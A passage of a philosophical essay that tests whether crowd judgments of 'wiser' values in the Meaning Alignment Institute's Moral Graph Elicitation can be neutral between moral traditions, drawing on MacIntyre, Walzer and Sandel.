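# Moral traditions and the neutrality of crowd judgments about wiser values

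## What it means to call one value wiser than another

An AI system that gives advice has to give some considerations more weight than others, and somebody has to decide which. Moral Graph Elicitation is a proposal to leave much of that decision to the public. People describe the values they want a chatbot to follow in a difficult conversation and judge which of two such values is wiser in that situation. Developers then build the chatbot's guidance from the answers. The proposal depends on "wiser" meaning roughly the same thing to people with very different ideas of how to live. A sceptic could object that people learn what counts as wise from a particular moral tradition, so a crowd's answers may show little more than which tradition most of its members belong to.

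Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give an example in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A parent, whose ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, asks a chatbot how to make him behave. Participants thought the chatbot's answer might be guided by values such as instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Raters, who judged whether moving from one value to another is a gain in wisdom, accepted the move from discipline to curiosity, at least when the problem is motivation. They found no such order between curiosity and family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move from curiosity to family environment a "shift in focus", because another good now seems important but the person has learned nothing new about the old one.

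The move away from discipline is different because the raters read a short story in which discipline and curiosity had always served the same good, a sense of achievement and personal growth. The story presents curiosity as the better way to reach it. The language model GPT-4 wrote the story, and no child appears in it. The narrator used to stick to routines and follow role models, and often ended up exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading that took no discipline.

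A person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, having learned to choose by A, they no longer need B there, and for a suitable reason. For example, A might clarify what mattered in B all along, or it might properly balance B with other things that matter.

An earlier version of the definition, in the August 2023 post *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, already had both parts. The post came from the Meaning Alignment Institute, where the three researchers work. It used an edge to mean that one consideration is "more comprehensive" than another, so that considering the first is enough. It also explained that the first value may contain the other or specify how to balance it with a further consideration. Family environment doesn't make curiosity unnecessary, since a parent who has learned to keep a happy home still has a use for curiosity when a child has homework. But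 making another value unnecessary is too easy a test on its own. A man who has stopped caring about honesty no longer needs it either, and nobody would call him wiser. The definition therefore depends mostly on the reason one value makes the other unnecessary, and that reason is stated in expressions like "what mattered" and "a proper balance", which people can interpret very differently.

The Meaning Alignment Institute states in *OpenAI x DFT*, its October 2023 report, that the comparisons are between values of about the same level of detail, so a value like "be good" does not count as more comprehensive just because it is more general. Raters judge whether the person in the story became wiser, using their own sense of the word rather than the definition. The Institute treats their answers as a proxy for the technical judgment. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the stories make raters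 more likely to use "wiser" in the intended sense but do not guarantee it.

### Values cards and the moral graph

Raters compare values in a narrow sense. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues take values to be criteria that people use in choosing, and not merely as means to something else. A single word like "freedom" is too vague to qualify, and slogans and goals are a different kind of thing. Someone picking a restaurant for catching up with an old friend, for example, needs a place that is open and allows for an intimate conversation. The opening hours are only a practical matter, but intimacy counts as a value because the person cherishes it about the friendship.

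A values card is a short text that lists what a person attends to when choosing by a value. It also has a title and a summary, but Klingefjord, in a talk with the same title as the paper, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, told his audience that they could ignore both. The list identifies the value. His example was honesty. One person who is trying to be honest notices how a statement feels in the body and whether they can fully stand behind it. Another watches for words that a listener might take too strongly, and a third wants rigorous methods behind every claim. These are different ways of acting, so they go on different cards, even though all three people would say that they value honesty. The discipline card from the parenting case lists role models, examples, strategies and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. The curiosity card lists moments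 when someone's eyes light up, signs of real interest, and openings for guiding a person towards a passion.

People rarely describe their values in this form, so a chatbot interviews them first. If a participant offers a rule or a slogan, the chatbot looks for the value behind it. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives the example of a young Christian woman who asks for advice about an abortion. A participant might want the chatbot to send her to the local religious leader, and the value behind this might be that she should have wise mentors in her life. The method is attractive because many people who would reject the rule could accept the value. But a believer may think that the religious leader has authority, and not just experience, in which case the card leaves out part of what they meant. If so, the interview removes some of the disagreement between traditions before any rater sees a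 pair of cards.

The moral graph is a network of values cards. An edge, or arrow, runs from one card to another where raters accept the move as a value upgrade, meaning a gain in wisdom. Each edge also carries a context, a short phrase such as "when the user is in distress", because a value may be wiser in one situation and not in another. To find the winning values for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages by the links between them. PageRank passes support along the edges, so if one rater thinks A wiser than B and another thinks D wiser than A, the vote for A also helps D. The researchers compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

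Klingefjord and colleagues have two objections to having participants vote on values, and they extend both to averaging and to "bridging", which means picking the statements that the most diverse groups agree on. First, people live in different circumstances. A single person in a city and someone with a family of twelve in a small town may each have the right values for their own life, and a total or an average loses the information about which values suit whom. Second, people's values improve as they meet new situations, and a method that looks for the most popular value, or the middle one, will settle on what most people already think even when a few have reached better values. Markets and bargaining do not have this fault, but they work by brokering deals within small groups, and a widely used AI system needs something that a whole population can approve.

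The graph is supposed to do better because it records how values fit together. Two values that seem to clash may belong to different contexts, or one may correct an omission in the other. Or a third value may show when to put honesty before tact, for example, and when to do the reverse. People on both sides can accept this third value as wiser than the one they started with. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper that restates the method, contrasts it on these grounds with voting, which treats values as competing preferences.

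This difference is real, but raters still vote on moves from one value to another, and an edge goes into the graph when a majority agree. The definition of "wiser" includes a person, the p who considers A wiser than B, but the finished edge does not. With p included, the judgment applies only to that person. One parent learned something about discipline, and another parent may not have. Once the edge guides a chatbot that talks to everyone, it works as though A were simply wiser than B. PageRank extends this further. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests that Alice's vote might reasonably count for Carla's value too, since Alice has in effect endorsed Betty's judgment in this area. That seems fair if Alice and Betty reason in much the same way. If they don't, Alice may have liked Betty's value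 for a reason that would lead her to reject Carla's.

### Gains in wisdom without an ultimate principle

Moral philosophers have often tried to justify particular judgments by deriving them from a supreme principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative or a rule to maximise pleasure. Klingefjord and colleagues claim that their definition doesn't need such a principle. Drawing again on Taylor, they describe moral learning as a series of steps from one set of values to another, each with a local justification. To justify a step, it is enough to see what was wrong or missing in the old value and how the new one corrects this.

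This is quite plausible as a description of how people learn. Parents usually conclude that the sticker chart was a mistake without consulting a theory of the good. If the claim holds, it removes one obstacle to agreement, because people who could never settle on a supreme principle might still agree about many steps.

But a local justification depends on what a person takes the earlier value to be for. In the story about astronomy, the narrator can see curiosity as an improvement only because discipline had been for the sake of achievement and growth. Another father might want his son to do the homework partly because it is dull. He thinks others cannot rely on a person who cannot do a dull duty, and he wants his son to become reliable. Curiosity takes away the occasion for discipline without clarifying what this father saw in it. He would call the move to curiosity a shift in focus, or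 a loss. By the definition he is not making a mistake, since he still needs discipline after learning about curiosity. So the same two cards, in the same context, are an upgrade for one parent but not for the other.

People get their ideas of what discipline is for partly from temperament and experience, and partly from moral traditions. A moral tradition is an argument about how to live that people carry on over generations, using shared texts, practices and standards of good reasoning. Its members disagree with each other all the time, but they share a sense of which considerations count and how to weigh them. A tradition is therefore different from a nation or a political party, and one country can contain several.

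Practical rationality is the set of standards people use to judge whether a reason for acting is good or bad. If one parent thinks "he would enjoy it more" is a strong reason for changing how a child does homework, and the other thinks it is hardly a reason at all, they differ in practical rationality. Two people can differ like this by accident, but it would be more troubling if the difference were systematic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, MacIntyre holds that such standards arise within the histories of particular traditions, and that there is no neutral forum outside them all.

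Klingefjord and colleagues' account of moral disagreement leaves little room for a clash between moral traditions. They think much conflict is illusory, because people mistake slogans for values or overlook a difference in context, and that much of the rest goes away once somebody finds a balancing value. They leave whatever remains out of the graph. They and the Meaning Alignment Institute also expect that some questions will turn out to be about power, with a winner and a loser. They expect these to show up as cycles in which A beats B and B beats A, because each group has stopped asking what is wise and started protecting its interests. But a clash between traditions could produce the same cycles even if everyone were sincerely asking what is wise.

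### Three senses of neutrality

The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes for a single model that people around the world can consider wise. This hope implies some kind of neutrality between moral traditions, and "neutrality" can mean at least three things.

A neutral standard is a test of "wiser" that every tradition concerned accepts and that is enough to decide the case. Two friends who disagree about which route to the station is quicker can settle it with a stopwatch. If they disagree about which route is the nicer walk, they may agree that a nice walk should be pleasant and still be unable to settle it. In the moral graph, the obvious candidate for a neutral standard is the definition of "wiser". People from many traditions could perhaps accept that a value is wiser if it does justice to what mattered in the old one. But this probably would not be enough to decide between discipline and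 curiosity, because the father who thinks homework ought to be dull could accept the definition and still deny that curiosity does justice to what mattered in discipline.

A verdict is neutral if members of every tradition concerned reach it, perhaps for different reasons. Suppose a Muslim, a vegetarian and a man on a low-salt diet all turn down ham at a dinner party. The host can safely take ham off the menu, but still knows very little about whether to serve chicken. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes Republicans and Democrats who began with different values and then agreed that a third was wiser than either. If the two groups represent different traditions, which is far from obvious, their agreement is a neutral verdict on that value, and it might or might not carry over to the next case.

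A neutral procedure has rules that favour no tradition, whatever the verdict. A family of five that chooses a film by giving everyone one vote is using a neutral procedure, even if three of them are under ten and they will probably watch a cartoon. The moral graph counts every rater's answer equally, but its rules also cover the interviews, the format of the cards and the stories, so its neutrality depends on those too. The Meaning Alignment Institute worried early on that the interviews might work better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians, for instance because of differences in English or education. Klingefjord and colleagues add that GPT-4's biases could get into the stories, and that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway a rater.

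A judgment can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. If everybody accepts a standard, and the standard decides the case, then everybody who applies it correctly will reach the same verdict. But the ham example shows that people can also reach the same verdict without such a standard. And a fair procedure can produce a verdict that one tradition accepts and all the others reject, because that tradition's members were the majority of those taking part. So when most raters agree that the move from discipline to curiosity made somebody wiser, we cannot tell from their agreement alone which kind of neutrality their judgment has, if any.

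## The argument that standards of practical reason belong to traditions

Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025), a Scottish-born philosopher who taught mainly in the United States, gave the best-known argument that people with very different ways of life will probably lack a neutral standard when they disagree about what to do. His argument grew out of a problem about Stalin, not about surveys.

In the 1950s MacIntyre was a Marxist who watched former Communists condemn Stalin's crimes in the name of moral principle. Trenery (2014) recounts that he condemned the crimes too, but wanted to know where the critics had got their principles and why anyone else should accept their authority. In the same decade he wrote that there is no neutral ground from which to judge between Christian morality and other moralities. He could not yet explain how a person might rationally choose between them. On Trenery's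 reading, the choice depended on a person's psychology. Someone who needed the hope of eternal happiness to make sense of morality should believe, and someone who could do without it might as well be an atheist.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre still denies that there is any neutral ground, but he now thinks people can have good reasons to leave one tradition for another. Most of the book is history, from Homer to the Scottish Enlightenment. The general argument is in the first chapter and in chapters 18 to 20.

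### From logic to tradition

MacIntyre begins with people who disagree about what it is to be practically rational. Some think that a rational person adds up the costs and benefits to himself. Others think that a rational person accepts the limits that any impartial person would agree to, and others again that a rational person aims at the true good of human beings. Suppose a woman has a good job in the city and an ageing father in a distant village. One friend asks what she would lose by moving home, another what anybody could fairly demand of a daughter, and another whether a good human life includes looking after one's father. They might all tell her to go. But if they don't, she can't settle the matter by asking which friend is the most reasonable, because that is what they disagree about. (In the London Review of Books' *Whose justice?*, Bernard Williams doubted that such people differ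 about the nature of practical reason, and not just about which considerations matter.)

Logic doesn't help her much. MacIntyre accepts that nobody can be rational while ignoring it, but all three friends can be consistent. She needs something to add to logic, and the thinkers of the Enlightenment hoped to supply it. They looked for principles that no rational person could deny, wherever and whenever that person was raised. MacIntyre calls this hope a great achievement in itself, in the passages that make up Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment blinded us*. But neither the Enlightenment thinkers nor their successors could agree on what the principles were.

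MacIntyre thinks that examples can't settle disputes between traditions about practical reason either. Quinn (1991), in *MacIntyre, Whose Justice?*, explains why with a dispute about reason and the passions. David Hume held that reason can only serve the passions, while Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas held that reason can direct them. If a man wants another drink but goes home instead, a follower of Hume will say that his affection for his family outweighed his thirst, while an Aristotelian will say that he saw what was good for him and corrected his desire. Each can describe any number of cases in this way, so such cases can't settle the dispute.

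The stories that raters read have the same weakness. Another writer could have described the narrator of the astronomy story as someone who works when he is in the mood and was lucky that night. When a rater sees only one description, that description has already partly shaped the verdict.

MacIntyre argues that people get their standards from the history of particular traditions, rather than from logic, agreed principles or examples. On his account, people inherit standards, find faults in them and replace them with better ones, which have authority because they correct those faults. He writes, "To justify is to narrate how the argument has gone so far." He calls such standards "tradition-constituted", meaning that they get both their content and their authority from a tradition. Quinn separates two claims: that people justify a standard by telling its history, and that a standard cannot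 be detached from the tradition in which people use it.

These standards also fit a way of life. Aristotle assumed that his readers were citizens of a small city-state, where people decided together how to order the goods of life. Hume, on MacIntyre's reading, assumed a society in which people trade to satisfy their desires. Blunden (2003), in *Justice and Tradition*, gives an example of the difference this can make. By the Calvinist ethics of Hume's day, a person facing starvation could justly steal to feed a family. Hume, as MacIntyre reads him, treated property rights as absolute, with no outside standard by which anyone could call a distribution unjust. Two neighbours in Edinburgh might therefore have agreed about how hungry a man was and what the law said, but disagreed about whether his hunger counted as a reason in deciding what was just.

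The argument can be set out in eight steps, the last two of which extend it to raters:

1. People judge reasons for acting by standards, which tell them what counts as a reason and how much it weighs.
2. Logic is one such standard, but people who reason consistently can still disagree about which reasons are good.
3. Nobody has found further principles that all rational people accept, and examples don't settle the matter, because people describe them by the standards they already have.
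4. The standards that people actually use got their content and authority in the history of particular traditions.
5. Nobody can reason about how to act from outside every tradition.
6. Rival traditions share some standards, but too few to settle their disputes.
7. To judge one value wiser than another is to judge the reasons for choosing by it.
8. So if the standards for good reasons depend on a tradition, a verdict of "wiser" depends on the rater's tradition, at least where the shared standards are too few.

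The claim that a verdict of "wiser" is about reasons is hard to dispute, since Klingefjord and colleagues' own definition depends on them. The move from failure to impossibility looks more doubtful, because three centuries of unsuccessful search do not prove that there are no principles for all rational people. MacIntyre can reply that his account explains why the search failed. This dispute hardly matters for judging raters, though, because they can only use standards they have, and a universal principle discovered later could not have informed their survey answers.

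### How much rival traditions share

MacIntyre argues that rival traditions are incommensurable, meaning only that they lack a shared standard sufficient to resolve their disagreements. People often take him to mean that traditions share no standards at all, so that members of one can make nothing of the reasoning of another, but he rejects this view in chapter 18. All the traditions in his book give some authority to logic, and he points out that otherwise their members could not disagree in the way they do. For example, a Calvinist and a Catholic who contradict each other about grace must both think that contradiction matters. They also share many texts.

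The claim that *every* verdict of "wiser" depends on the rater's tradition would need the strong thesis, and it is rather implausible. Suppose a father punishes his daughter every evening for her bad marks, and then finds out that she can't see the blackboard. He stops punishing her and buys her glasses. A Confucian, a Baptist and a utilitarian will all think that he has become wiser, because they agree that punishment doesn't cure short sight, and probably also that one shouldn't punish children for what they can't help.

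MacIntyre's weaker thesis supports the claim that if shared standards do not decide a case, the verdict depends on the tradition of the person giving it. This is all that a critic of the moral graph needs, because people need guidance where reasonable people disagree and hardly need a graph for cases like the glasses. But the critic then has to show, for each case, that shared standards do not decide it. MacIntyre offers no list of such cases. The young Christian woman's question about an abortion is probably one, but it is less clear whether the choice between discipline and curiosity is. Two parents who disagree about homework may have different standards, or they may share standards and one of them may misjudge what homework is like for a ten-year-old.

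MacIntyre claims that standards of practical reason depend on a tradition for their authority as well as their content. Someone outside the tradition may therefore understand a standard perfectly well and not yet have a reason to accept it. His argument needs this stronger claim, because learning a standard from a tradition doesn't by itself make the resulting judgments partial to it. A girl in Kerala learns from her teacher that seven eights are fifty-six, but her answer doesn't reflect a Keralan point of view. If raters merely learned how to judge from their traditions, their verdicts might be neutral in the same way.

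MacIntyre doubts that most modern people belong to a single tradition, as the raters so far have. He thinks they grow up with a mixture of fragments from Puritan, Catholic and Jewish sources, from the French and Scottish Enlightenments, and from later economic and political liberalism. An American rater might judge homework by Puritan standards and careers by economic ones without noticing. Her verdict on discipline would then reflect whichever fragment came to mind, rather than a whole tradition's teaching on raising children.

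This makes the challenge harder to state but no less serious. A developer who knew that a rater was a Thomist could work out which standards lay behind her answers, but he can't do this if she holds only fragments of traditions. He also can't assume that a Republican and a Democrat who agree are drawing on different traditions, since they may have picked up the same fragment at the same kind of school. In his last chapter, MacIntyre asks how a person without a settled tradition should choose among rival ones, and his answer begins "that will depend upon who you are and how you understand yourself". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such a person may come to find one tradition compelling, but that this isn't guaranteed.

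### Crisis and defeat

MacIntyre thinks people can have a reason to change traditions, even though their standards of practical reason belong to a tradition, because a tradition gives its members the means to find out that it is failing.

In MacIntyre's account, a tradition of enquiry develops in three stages. At first people accept certain texts and certain persons, such as bards, kings or prophets, without question. Then they notice inadequacies, such as when two respected teachers read the same text in incompatible ways, or when something happens for which the text gives no guidance. At the third stage they reformulate their beliefs to remove the inadequacies, and can then explain what was wrong with the old beliefs by comparing them with the new ones. Early notes in *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* that to count as a tradition of enquiry, a group also needs goals that give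 its changes of belief a continuous direction, even though it may revise the goals on the way. Members also keep track of their unsolved problems, which Flett, in *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Enquiry in Polanyian Perspective*, describes as their measure of progress.

A tradition is in an epistemological crisis when it can no longer solve its central problems by its own standards. Its trusted methods make no progress, or each attempted solution reveals a new contradiction. MacIntyre introduced the idea in a 1977 essay with some examples from private life. In one, a man who believes that his employers and colleagues think highly of him is suddenly fired. He needs to know what they really thought of him and how he could have misread them for so long. Until he does, he can't tell which of his other impressions to trust.

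Members of a tradition in crisis can't resolve it by going back to what they believed before. They need new concepts, which MacIntyre says must meet three requirements. First, the concepts must enable them to solve the problems that had defeated them. Second, members must be able to explain why they couldn't solve those problems earlier, since otherwise they might only have found a solution that happens to work. Third, the new ideas must keep some fundamental continuity with the beliefs that had defined the tradition until then. Without that continuity, members may have a good theory, but they haven't repaired their own tradition.

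Imagine a religious community that gives its children dull duties because its members believe this makes people reliable. After a generation or two, they notice that many of the young do their duties only when an elder is watching. The elders add more duties, and the problem gets worse. The method no longer works by the community's own standard, since it doesn't produce reliable people, and no outsider has had to point this out.

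One of the elders might find a solution in the community's own texts. She argues from them that duties were always supposed to teach care for the people who rely on them, and that her colleagues had let this turn into obedience. The community sends the children to work alongside those people, and the children become reliable even when alone. She has solved the problem and explained why the earlier teaching failed, and the other members can recognise their old beliefs in her proposal.

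Or the answer might come from the neighbours, who bring up their children on curiosity and whose children finish what they start whether or not anybody is looking. The neighbours explain that a child who does a task only because somebody demands it learns to pay attention to that person rather than the task. If the elders find this convincing *by their own standards*, they have a good reason to give up their method, even though nothing in their old beliefs led up to the new one.

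In a case like this, MacIntyre says that one tradition has rationally defeated another. The continuity requirement no longer applies, since the solution comes from a rival. Flett describes this as a break in the defeated tradition, and Quinn gives only the two remaining conditions: the rival must provide the means to solve the problem and explain the failure in a way that is cogent by the standards of those who failed. The elders and the neighbours each used their own standards, and nobody appealed to a neutral one. If the elders still refuse to admit defeat, they have lost their warrant for claiming that their beliefs are true, but they may go on claiming it for centuries.

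For curiosity to defeat discipline in this sense, people who value discipline for its own reasons would have to find that it had failed them when judged by those reasons. The astronomy story shows something much weaker, since its narrator never valued discipline as a way of becoming reliable. MacIntyre's account also implies that some raters' answers are better evidence than others. Votes against discipline from people who never valued it are almost no evidence that it has been defeated. A vote from someone who lived by it and can explain where it went wrong is much better evidence, but the moral graph counts both votes the same.

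### The relativist and the perspectivist

MacIntyre uses the possibility of defeat against two opponents who accept that people have no standards of reason except those of some tradition. The relativist concludes that nobody can rationally decide any issue between rival traditions, but the elders did decide one. MacIntyre's argument requires only that this can happen. He admits that it often does not, and that very different traditions coexist for very long periods while their members make no progress in settling their disagreements.

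The relativist could therefore renew the challenge with traditions that have not met a crisis. MacIntyre replies that this challenge has no rational basis, whether or not the relativist belongs to a tradition. If he belongs to one of the rival traditions and it is in good order, he has every reason to trust its standards and none to think the issue undecidable. If he belongs to no tradition, he has no standards of reason with which to argue for anything. Quinn and others have found gaps in this dilemma, and it is less persuasive than the argument from defeat.

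The perspectivist argues that since each tradition has its own standards, nobody should call the others false, and we should treat them all as partial views, like photographs of a mountain from different sides. MacIntyre thinks this misunderstands what people in a tradition are claiming. They claim that their beliefs are true, and on Flett's account this amounts to claiming that no future question or discovery will show those beliefs to be inadequate. They can turn out to be wrong about that, but someone who sincerely believes it can't also regard a rival's contrary belief as just another partial view. The perspectivist can admire all the traditions equally only because he hasn't joined any of them. This objection doesn't require traditions to be sealed off from one another. Bernstein, in *Whose Justice?*, stresses that MacIntyre doesn't see rival traditions as closed worlds.

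On MacIntyre's view, a rater who calls curiosity wiser is making a claim about what is wise, not merely reporting that her people like curiosity. She may be right, even though she got her standards from a tradition that others don't share. But she can't show that she is right to someone whose standards differ, unless his own have run into problems or the two of them share enough standards to argue from. The challenge to the moral graph is therefore that her verdict can be true and still fail to provide a neutral standard.

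A developer might adopt perspectivism to avoid choosing between traditions. He could keep a separate moral graph for each tradition and present them as several sides of one truth. But many members of those traditions would think he had misrepresented their beliefs, and he would be treating it as settled that the traditions share one truth, which those members dispute.

### A second first language

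The elders could judge the neighbours' explanation only because they understood it. MacIntyre thinks such understanding is difficult and rare. In chapters 19 and 20 he compares acquiring it to learning a language as a child does, by living among its speakers rather than by matching its words to words one already knows. He calls a language learned this way a "second first language". Someone who has learned it can think in it directly, and so can see how things look to people who speak only that language.

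MacIntyre's example is place names. The Irish name Doire Columcille means the oak grove of Saint Columba, who founded a monastery there in the sixth century. The English name for the same town, Londonderry, refers to the London companies that settled it in the seventeenth. A dictionary can treat the two names as equivalent, and either works in a postal address. But an Irish-speaking Catholic who uses the Irish name is also saying whose town it is and how long it has been theirs, and someone who uses the English name is saying something different. MacIntyre thinks names that only identify a location belong to a society whose members share very few beliefs and allegiances. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre himself was formed by two cultures. An aunt taught him Scots Gaelic, and he later contrasted the Gaelic culture of stories with the modern culture of theories.

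A moral word such as "duty" may pick out the same chores in two households but have quite different reasons attached to it. MacIntyre argues that a person who speaks only one of two languages will usually think a translation between them is complete, because she can't see what is missing. Only someone who knows both well can tell that some things in one have no equivalent in the other. He holds that modern people tend to assume instead that they can translate any text from any culture into their own language if they take enough trouble.

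Flett distinguishes two levels at which members of rival traditions can talk to each other. At the first, each side describes the other in its own terms, which helps people find out where they differ and may give them an answer to some minor question. A crisis requires the second level, at which people describe *themselves* from the rival's point of view and see their own failures as the rival sees them. MacIntyre says that this takes a "rare gift of empathy". He counts Aquinas, who was trained in two traditions at once, among the few who had it.

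By this measure, the raters of a moral graph are badly placed to judge between traditions. They read two short cards and a story of a few sentences, and the cards resemble a phrasebook. A secular rater will find a card about wise mentors easy to understand, and she may conclude that some other value is wiser. But she has judged the value as written on the card, and she cannot tell how much of a believer's own value the card captures.

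Comparing cards in pairs raises a related problem. MacIntyre thinks people can't judge one part of a tradition, such as its idea of justice, without judging the whole, because its members use each part to support the others. The community's dull duties make sense alongside what its members believe about promises, work, old age and God. A card for discipline leaves these beliefs out. Any short survey may have this weakness, but on MacIntyre's view a longer one would too, because no list of things to attend to would include the reasons for attending to them.

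A developer could try to recruit raters who are fluent in both traditions. These might include converts, people whose parents came from different faiths, or a doctor who grew up in a village with traditional healers. On MacIntyre's view, their verdicts would deserve extra weight. But there would be few of them, and converts have already taken a side. MacIntyre also gives no test for when a person is fluent enough, so a losing party could always complain that the judge hadn't understood. Requiring this fluency is most reasonable in disputes between whole ways of life. It would be absurd in the case of the glasses, where people share everything they need for a verdict.

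MacIntyre's account of learning also gives a reason to doubt that votes should count equally. He compares the student of a tradition to an apprentice in a craft, who must acquire skills and some virtues of character before he can tell good work from bad. Flett quotes his remark that people must already have arrived at certain conclusions before they can enquire well. Nobody would choose the better of two violins by asking a random sample of the public. If practical wisdom also requires such training, one vote per rater is a fair rule only for those who don't believe in moral apprenticeship, which is part of many religious and philosophical traditions.

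### Walzer and Sandel

MacIntyre is often listed as a communitarian, along with the American political philosophers Michael Walzer and Michael Sandel, though he rejects the label. Communitarian philosophers became prominent in the 1980s as critics of liberal political theory. They share the complaint that liberals describe people as if they had no history and belonged to no community. But they give different reasons for thinking that a rater's background matters, and each reason leads to different advice.

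In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer argues that no good has a single natural meaning, and that the right way to distribute a good depends on what it means to the members of a society. Bread can be food, the body of Christ, a symbol of the Sabbath or a means of hospitality, and people who hold it sacred will distribute it by a different rule from people who are just hungry. Medieval Christians in Europe thought that everybody needed salvation, so they made the care of souls a public matter, with a priest in every parish, and left the care of bodies mostly to private arrangement. Their descendants have more or less reversed this. Walzer does not think either group got a universal standard of justice wrong, because he holds that a society is just when its members live by their shared understandings.

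On this view, ordinary people are very good judges of their own society. A survey of raters in Ohio could be an excellent way to find out what schooling means in Ohio, and it would require neither fluency in a rival tradition nor a crisis. But the answers would have authority only in Ohio, so a moral graph built from them would be the wrong guide for a chatbot in Jakarta, even if every rater agreed.

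Walzer also thinks that when members of a society dispute the meaning of a good, justice requires them to be faithful to the dispute and to provide ways for people to express and settle it. This is awkward for a method that keeps the edges most raters accept and leaves out the remaining disagreements. If half of a country sees schooling as preparation for work and the other half sees it as preparation for citizenship, a chatbot that adopts either view without acknowledging the dispute misdescribes the society.

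Walzer's community also differs from MacIntyre's tradition. It is usually a political community, such as a country, whose members share meanings because they live together. In MacIntyre's account, members of a tradition can find out that they were wrong and their rivals were right. Walzer leaves less room for this. A critic in his sense mainly holds people to meanings they already share, for example by pointing out that they call medicine a common need and then sell it to the highest bidder. He accepts that a caste society could be just by its own standards if its members really shared the beliefs behind it, a conclusion many of his readers could not accept.

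Walzer's second book on the subject, *Thick and Thin* (1994), limits this argument. It opens with television pictures from Prague in 1989, where marchers carried signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew at once what they meant, and he thinks nearly everybody else who watched did too. The marchers wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and to the privileges of the party elite. They would have disagreed with him, and with each other, about how to run a health service. He calls the detailed morality of a particular society "thick", and the part that people everywhere can recognise "thin". The thin part consists mostly of prohibitions, such as those against murder, torture and tyranny.

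When MacIntyre says in 1988 what his traditions share, he names nothing as substantial as Walzer's thin morality. The difference matters for raters because thin morality would allow many neutral verdicts. People from any number of traditions could agree that a man who stops torturing prisoners has become wiser, and each could give reasons from their own thick morality. But Walzer adds that people do not build the rest of morality on the thin part. He thinks morality is thick from the start, and people notice the overlap when a crisis or a common enemy brings it out. So developers could not start from thin agreement and work up to an answer about homework. A worldwide moral graph might give reliable verdicts on tyranny but no neutral ones on most of what people ask a chatbot.

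Sandel focuses on the person who judges. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) he criticises John Rawls, the most influential liberal philosopher of the time, who had asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society or their own idea of a good life. Sandel doubts that anyone would be left to do the choosing, because some attachments are part of who a person is, unlike membership of a tennis club. A woman may be somebody's daughter, a Jew and a citizen of a republic, and she discovers these facts about herself more than she chooses them. Without any such attachments, Sandel argues, she would be a person without character or moral depth rather than an ideally free and rational judge.

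If he is right, telling raters to put their backgrounds aside and judge as anybody would is no use, because raters who succeeded would have no standards left to judge by. The stories about value upgrades could also mislead for a reason that has little to do with standards. A rater for whom discipline is a habit can easily imagine doing without it. For another rater, hard and thankless work may be what it means to belong to her family, so when the narrator stops needing discipline, she sees someone who has stopped being one of them. She might understand why he is happier but still not consider him wiser.

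Sandel's view gives less support than MacIntyre's to the step from traditions to raters, because Sandel doesn't claim that people's standards of reasoning divide into rival traditions. Two people with different attachments can weigh reasons in much the same way, and a person can reflect on an attachment and reinterpret or even reject it. We can't infer what a rater will say about homework, or that she will be wrong, from the fact that she is a devoted daughter.

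In a preface to the 1998 edition of his book, Sandel disagrees with communitarians who base justice on whatever values prevail in a community. He gives the example of segregated towns in the American South, where most white residents did not want Martin Luther King to march. If the community's values decided the matter, those residents would have had a good case for stopping him. Sandel thinks King had the right to march because his cause was worthy, regardless of how many people in Alabama could see that at the time.

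## Objections to the argument, and the replies

Few of MacIntyre's critics deny that people learn how to reason from those who bring them up. They object to what he concludes from this, and several think he contradicts himself. Lott (2002), in *Reasonably Traditional*, sorts these charges into two groups. He places the philosopher John Haldane among the critics who think parts of MacIntyre's account contradict each other. Others think that merely stating the account requires MacIntyre to make a kind of claim that it rules out.

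### Is the thesis true only for MacIntyre?

Suppose a liberal asks MacIntyre whether his thesis about traditions is itself neutral between them. If he says yes, people can establish at least one important truth about reasoning without relying on any particular tradition, and the thesis is false. If he says no, the thesis belongs to his own Thomist tradition, and she need not accept it. Seipel (2020), in *In defense of the rationality of traditions*, describes a similar dilemma posed by recent commentators, who argue that MacIntyre's theory of how traditions can be rational either conflicts with his own conception of rationality or depends on the standards of his particular tradition.

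Lott replies that the charge confuses the justification of a claim with its truth. On MacIntyre's view, a tradition's standards determine what reasons its members have for a belief. It doesn't follow that the belief is true only for people who have those reasons. Only someone who knows English could have written the sentence "Whatever people say, they say in some language," but it is also true of people in Osaka. In the same way, MacIntyre may get his reasons from Aristotle and Aquinas and still be right about Confucians.

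The liberal may still ask why she should believe MacIntyre. Lott points out that MacIntyre's case against universal standards rests on the Enlightenment's failure to find any, not on a contradiction in the idea. The liberal can weigh this evidence by her own standards. If it doesn't persuade her, MacIntyre has no further argument that she is bound to accept. His theory predicts that this will sometimes happen, but that gives it little support, since many bad theories also predict that people will reject them.

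But the theory isn't incoherent, and a critic of the moral graph can use it. She can hold that raters' verdicts depend on their traditions without claiming to stand outside every tradition herself. The same reply also protects Klingefjord and colleagues. Their definition of "wiser" owes a good deal to Charles Taylor, but that doesn't refute it, because an idea that came from Taylor may be true of people who have never heard of him. This doesn't settle whether those people have any reason to accept the idea, which matters for a chatbot that gives them advice.

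### The standards behind a defeat

The elders who gave up dull duties after listening to their neighbours seem to have followed a rule. Jennifer Herdt, a scholar of religious ethics, tried to state it in a 1998 article in the *Journal of Religion*, calling it Rt. Suppose tradition A is in an epistemological crisis, and tradition B has no similar crisis and can explain A's convincingly by A's own standards. Then rationality requires A's members to acknowledge that B is rationally superior.

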